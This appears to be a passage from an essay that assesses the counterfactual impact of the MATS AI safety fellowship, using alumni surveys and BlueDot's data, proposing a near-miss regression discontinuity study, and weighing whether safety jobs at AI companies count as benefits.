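Other evidence also suggests that people tend to become interested before they reach MATS. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 82 named a university group and only six named SERI MATS. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was tiny, so the low number doesn't show that MATS had little effect. But it does suggest that other things usually came first. Kidd, for example, was asked to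 rank his own influences for the same essay, and he put his university's effective altruism group first, the MATS reading group fifth and the MATS research phase last of seven.

### What alumni credit to MATS

The main published evidence for an effect is alumni's own opinion. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS brought it forward by more than six months according to 10%, and by one to six months according to 14%. Only 8% said MATS made the publication much better.

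The 78% presumably refers to the 49 or so respondents who had published any alignment research, which makes it about 38 people. It can't be a share of all 72 respondents, because that would be 56 people, more than had published. The 38 include everyone who answered "possibly". The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

The answers are good evidence that MATS changed what its fellows worked on, but they don't show how many would have left the field or never entered it without MATS. Fellows do a project that their mentor helps to choose, so it's not surprising that many of the resulting papers wouldn't otherwise exist. The same people might have written different papers somewhere else.

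Of the surveyed alumni who had got past a first round of job interviews, only 8% said MATS hadn't contributed to their progress. About half said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers recognise. In MATS's later survey, from 2025, 32 alumni credited the programme with better skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor.

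Better skills benefit the field whoever gets the job. A stronger CV or a reference mainly helps one candidate beat another, so it can matter a great deal to the alumnus and much less to the field. But a commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that admission to a selective programme also helps organisations find good candidates in less time. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what the search would otherwise have cost them.

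A few alumni thought MATS had made things worse. One said the experience had slowed their involvement in the field. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether that was a good thing.

### Would someone else have done the job?

None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026 alone. If she is right, the junior researchers MATS mostly trains are the easiest people to replace.

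Kidd's own figures also suggest this. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that applications from would-be fellows were growing by 80% a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. With more applicants for each job, an employer who loses one good candidate should find it easier to get another. Kidd concluded that the field needed more training programmes and more founders. He could be right about the training if most applicants aren't yet good enough to hire, but showing this would require evidence from employers about the applicants they reject.

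Founders are the strongest case for an effect, because they create jobs instead of filling them. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS in 2024 that Apollo Research, which he founded, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". He repeated this for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in 2026, explaining that MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda and that he found his first colleagues there. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, by contrast, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

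Hobbhahn's account is specific and he has stuck to it, so it deserves a fair amount of weight. But he also credits a personal grant, the encouragement of people he met in the Bay Area and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting capital. All of these could have been necessary, and giving each of them full credit for Apollo would count it several times.

He had also been doing AI safety research on that grant before he joined MATS, and had prepared for it with a master's and a doctorate. He would probably be working in the field today without MATS, so he would have counted towards an 80% placement rate either way. MATS changed what he did in the field. A placement rate can therefore miss the programme's largest effects, and it can also count people who didn't need the programme's help.

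The founders MATS likes to mention are the most successful ones, so their careers are little guide to the rest of the 10%. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said he had done little to encourage founders beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting interested fellows to speak to him. He expected that most of the founders had already wanted to start something.

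### BlueDot's starting point

Unlike MATS, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has published how many of its students were already in the field when they started. It reviewed the applications of the 342 people it admitted to its 2022 alignment course and judged that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 (37%) were doing so more or less full-time, based on their online profiles and a survey.

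The increase of 105 is a better starting point than the 123 for estimating the course's effect, but BlueDot didn't claim credit for all of it. According to their applications, 85 of the 105 already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot thought it had helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believed most of them would not be in the field without the course. So the course may have brought in fewer than 20 of its 123 alumni who work in AI safety.

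Even this is partly guesswork, because the field grew quickly between 2022 and 2024 and some of the 20 might have heard about it in another way. Someone who took the course and then joined MATS could also be counted as a success by both organisations. Kidd himself took an earlier version of the course before the MATS pilot.

MATS could easily do the same exercise, since it asks applicants about their experience and motivation. The share of its fellows who already wanted to work in AI safety is probably higher than BlueDot's, because MATS is a bigger commitment and is more selective. We should therefore expect most of its effect to come from making people faster or better at the work, and less from bringing in people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

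### Comparing fellows with near misses

A starting point can't tell us what would have happened next. For that, Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. For MATS it would work roughly like this:

1. Take the scores or rankings from past admissions rounds, and find the point at which offers stopped.
2. Pick out the fellows who narrowly got in and the applicants who narrowly missed.
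3. Look up both groups 18 months after the decision and record who is working full-time on AI safety. Publications would be a secondary measure.
4. Compare the two groups. If the share in AI safety jumps at the cut-off, the jump is the estimated effect of getting into MATS.

The method relies on the two groups being nearly the same to begin with. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would be much less useful, since MATS rejects many plainly weaker applicants. Luck plays a large part in who gets in near the cutoff. MATS (2026) found that application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. This probably understates how informative applications are across the whole pool, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. But it suggests that the last person admitted and the first person rejected are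 often hard to tell apart.

Nobody would have to answer a survey, because jobs and publications are mostly public. MATS collected applicants' scores for a different purpose, so it would need their consent or a documented legal justification to use them.

The useful cut-offs at MATS are in the mentors' own rankings. MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in Summer 2026, and they are the obvious comparison group. The automated score that cut that summer's field to about 600 is less useful, because the lowest scorers who got through had almost no chance of a place. People just above and just below that line mostly ended up outside MATS, so comparing them wouldn't show whether MATS made a difference.

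Even so, one cohort is too small to measure the difference precisely. Suppose that 48 of the 60 fellows nearest the cut-off (80%) were working in AI safety 18 months later, along with 39 of 60 near misses (65%). The difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 31 points. With four such cohorts, it would narrow to between about 7 and 23 points. Thomas-Walters suggested pooling several programmes for this reason, though the result would be less specific to MATS.

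Near misses may also reapply successfully or join a different fellowship. The study would then measure how much better MATS is than the next-best option. That difference could be small even if fellowships in general do a lot of good.

More fundamentally, the design measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that a programme exists mainly for its best few participants, who may have more impact than everyone else combined. No near miss is comparable to those top participants. When a different commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the effect may be largest near the cut-off.

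Her answer is convincing about whether people enter the field, but less so about what they do there. Hobbhahn was already committed to AI safety, and he still says that Apollo depended on MATS. If the study measured only whether people were "working full-time on AI safety", it would record no effect on someone like him. It could show whether MATS should admit 130 people instead of 120, but not whether MATS is worth having.

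### Kidd's replies

Kidd replied in the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to ensure that none of them would have been hired otherwise. He added that there were many such cases, and named Sara Price at Anthropic. He also argued that the best applicants would take a full-time job at an organisation like Redwood or METR if they could get one, because MATS pays less and has less prestige.

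This is a reasonable argument that most fellows couldn't have gone straight into such a job, but it doesn't show whether they would have waited three months or three years. If speed is the aim, the 80% is the wrong number to advertise, and MATS should report how long its fellows take to find their first safety job compared with applicants who narrowly missed out. Thomas-Walters made a similar point, adding that this would be easier to study. The comparison would also have to allow for time spent in MATS, which can be well over six months with the extension. Fellows do useful research in that time, but they don't necessarily reach a job any sooner.

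Another commenter wanted MATS to go further and choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that there may be only a few years until AI matches human abilities in general, so every cohort counts. Mentors also volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he expects that the best mentors would not accept weaker fellows. The results would also take a long time, since the most important outcomes typically appear six to 18 months after the programme.

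The point about mentors is a good reason not to award all the places by lottery, but a weaker objection to a lottery among the few applicants whom a mentor considers about equal. None of Kidd's objections applies to the near-miss study, which would use past decisions without changing any cohort. As Thomas-Walters replied, urgency is an argument in its favour. Kidd showed interest in cheaper kinds of evidence, such as a panel of experts judging fellows' final projects, or a database that follows the careers of everyone in the field.

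He also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several "highly detailed" investigations of MATS's impact but had never published them. They may well be better than anything public, because the funder can ask for data that outsiders can't see. But a funder could decide whether MATS is a better use of its money than the alternatives without a comparison group, and readers can't tell whether Coefficient Giving used one. Kidd at first doubted that an independent evaluation would be better, then clarified that he would prefer one if the team were good enough, and that such people are scarce.

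Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing to it is the 2025 alumni survey. MATS treats the survey's results as an upper bound on its impact because satisfied and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

### Is a placement a benefit?

So far, a job in AI safety has counted as a good outcome. Some of Kidd's critics disagree, and the part of the dispute with the most statistics is probably the least important.

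Kidd's estimate of how many capabilities hires would cancel out one safety hire has risen from between five and ten to about 100, though he still thinks ten isn't crazy. The reasoning is that far fewer people work on safety, so one more makes a bigger difference there. With eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, the change hardly matters. The capabilities hire cancels 2.5% of the benefit from the eight safety hires at five to one, and about 0.1% at 100 to one. To wipe out the benefit, a capabilities hire would have to do 40 times as much harm as Kidd's most pessimistic estimate implies.

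But this assumes that all the safety jobs do good. In the November 2025 discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter described helping with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020. The participant they most clearly influenced seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The commenter called this "paradoxical impact" and warned that recruiters know very little about what people will do with the careers they helped start.

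Kidd replied that very few alumni did capabilities work at frontier labs, about 2% by his estimate. He also said that 27% of alumni were "at frontier labs", which the commenter said they would find very alarming if they were in his position. Kidd had misdescribed the 27%, which was the share of alumni in AI safety who worked at for-profit companies of any kind. Since 80% of alumni were in AI safety, that is 22% of all alumni, or about 65 people if he was using the same group of 303 as the headline claim. For-profit companies include small safety start-ups, so the share of alumni doing safety work at frontier labs must be lower than 22%.

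Someone who thinks those jobs are useless can therefore subtract at most 22 points from the 80%, which leaves 58%. Someone who thinks they are harmful would have to subtract more. For the total to be zero, each for-profit safety job would need to do about 2.6 times as much harm as each of the other safety jobs does good. That is a strong claim, but much easier to imagine than the factor of 40 for capabilities work. The verdict on MATS therefore depends far more on the value of safety work at AI companies than on the number of alumni who end up in capabilities.

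Habryka doubts that this work has achieved much. He argued in the same discussion that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models, despite all the safety researchers who had gone to work at the leading labs. Moonshot could copy methods that researchers elsewhere had developed and published, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also supports only the claim that the jobs are useless. He argues separately that they do harm, because he thinks lab employees face pressure to play down the risks.

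Another commenter asked why scarce charitable funding should pay to train recruits for some of the richest companies in the world, even if safety work at the labs is useful. Such companies can afford to search widely and pay well, so they should be among the employers most able to find someone else. Kidd said elsewhere in the discussion that Anthropic, at least, had a hard time finding people for its safety teams who also shared its mission.

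If Kidd is right about that, MATS deserves more credit for any good its alumni do at Anthropic and more blame for any harm. If Anthropic could easily have hired similar people, MATS made little difference there, and its critics have less to worry about.
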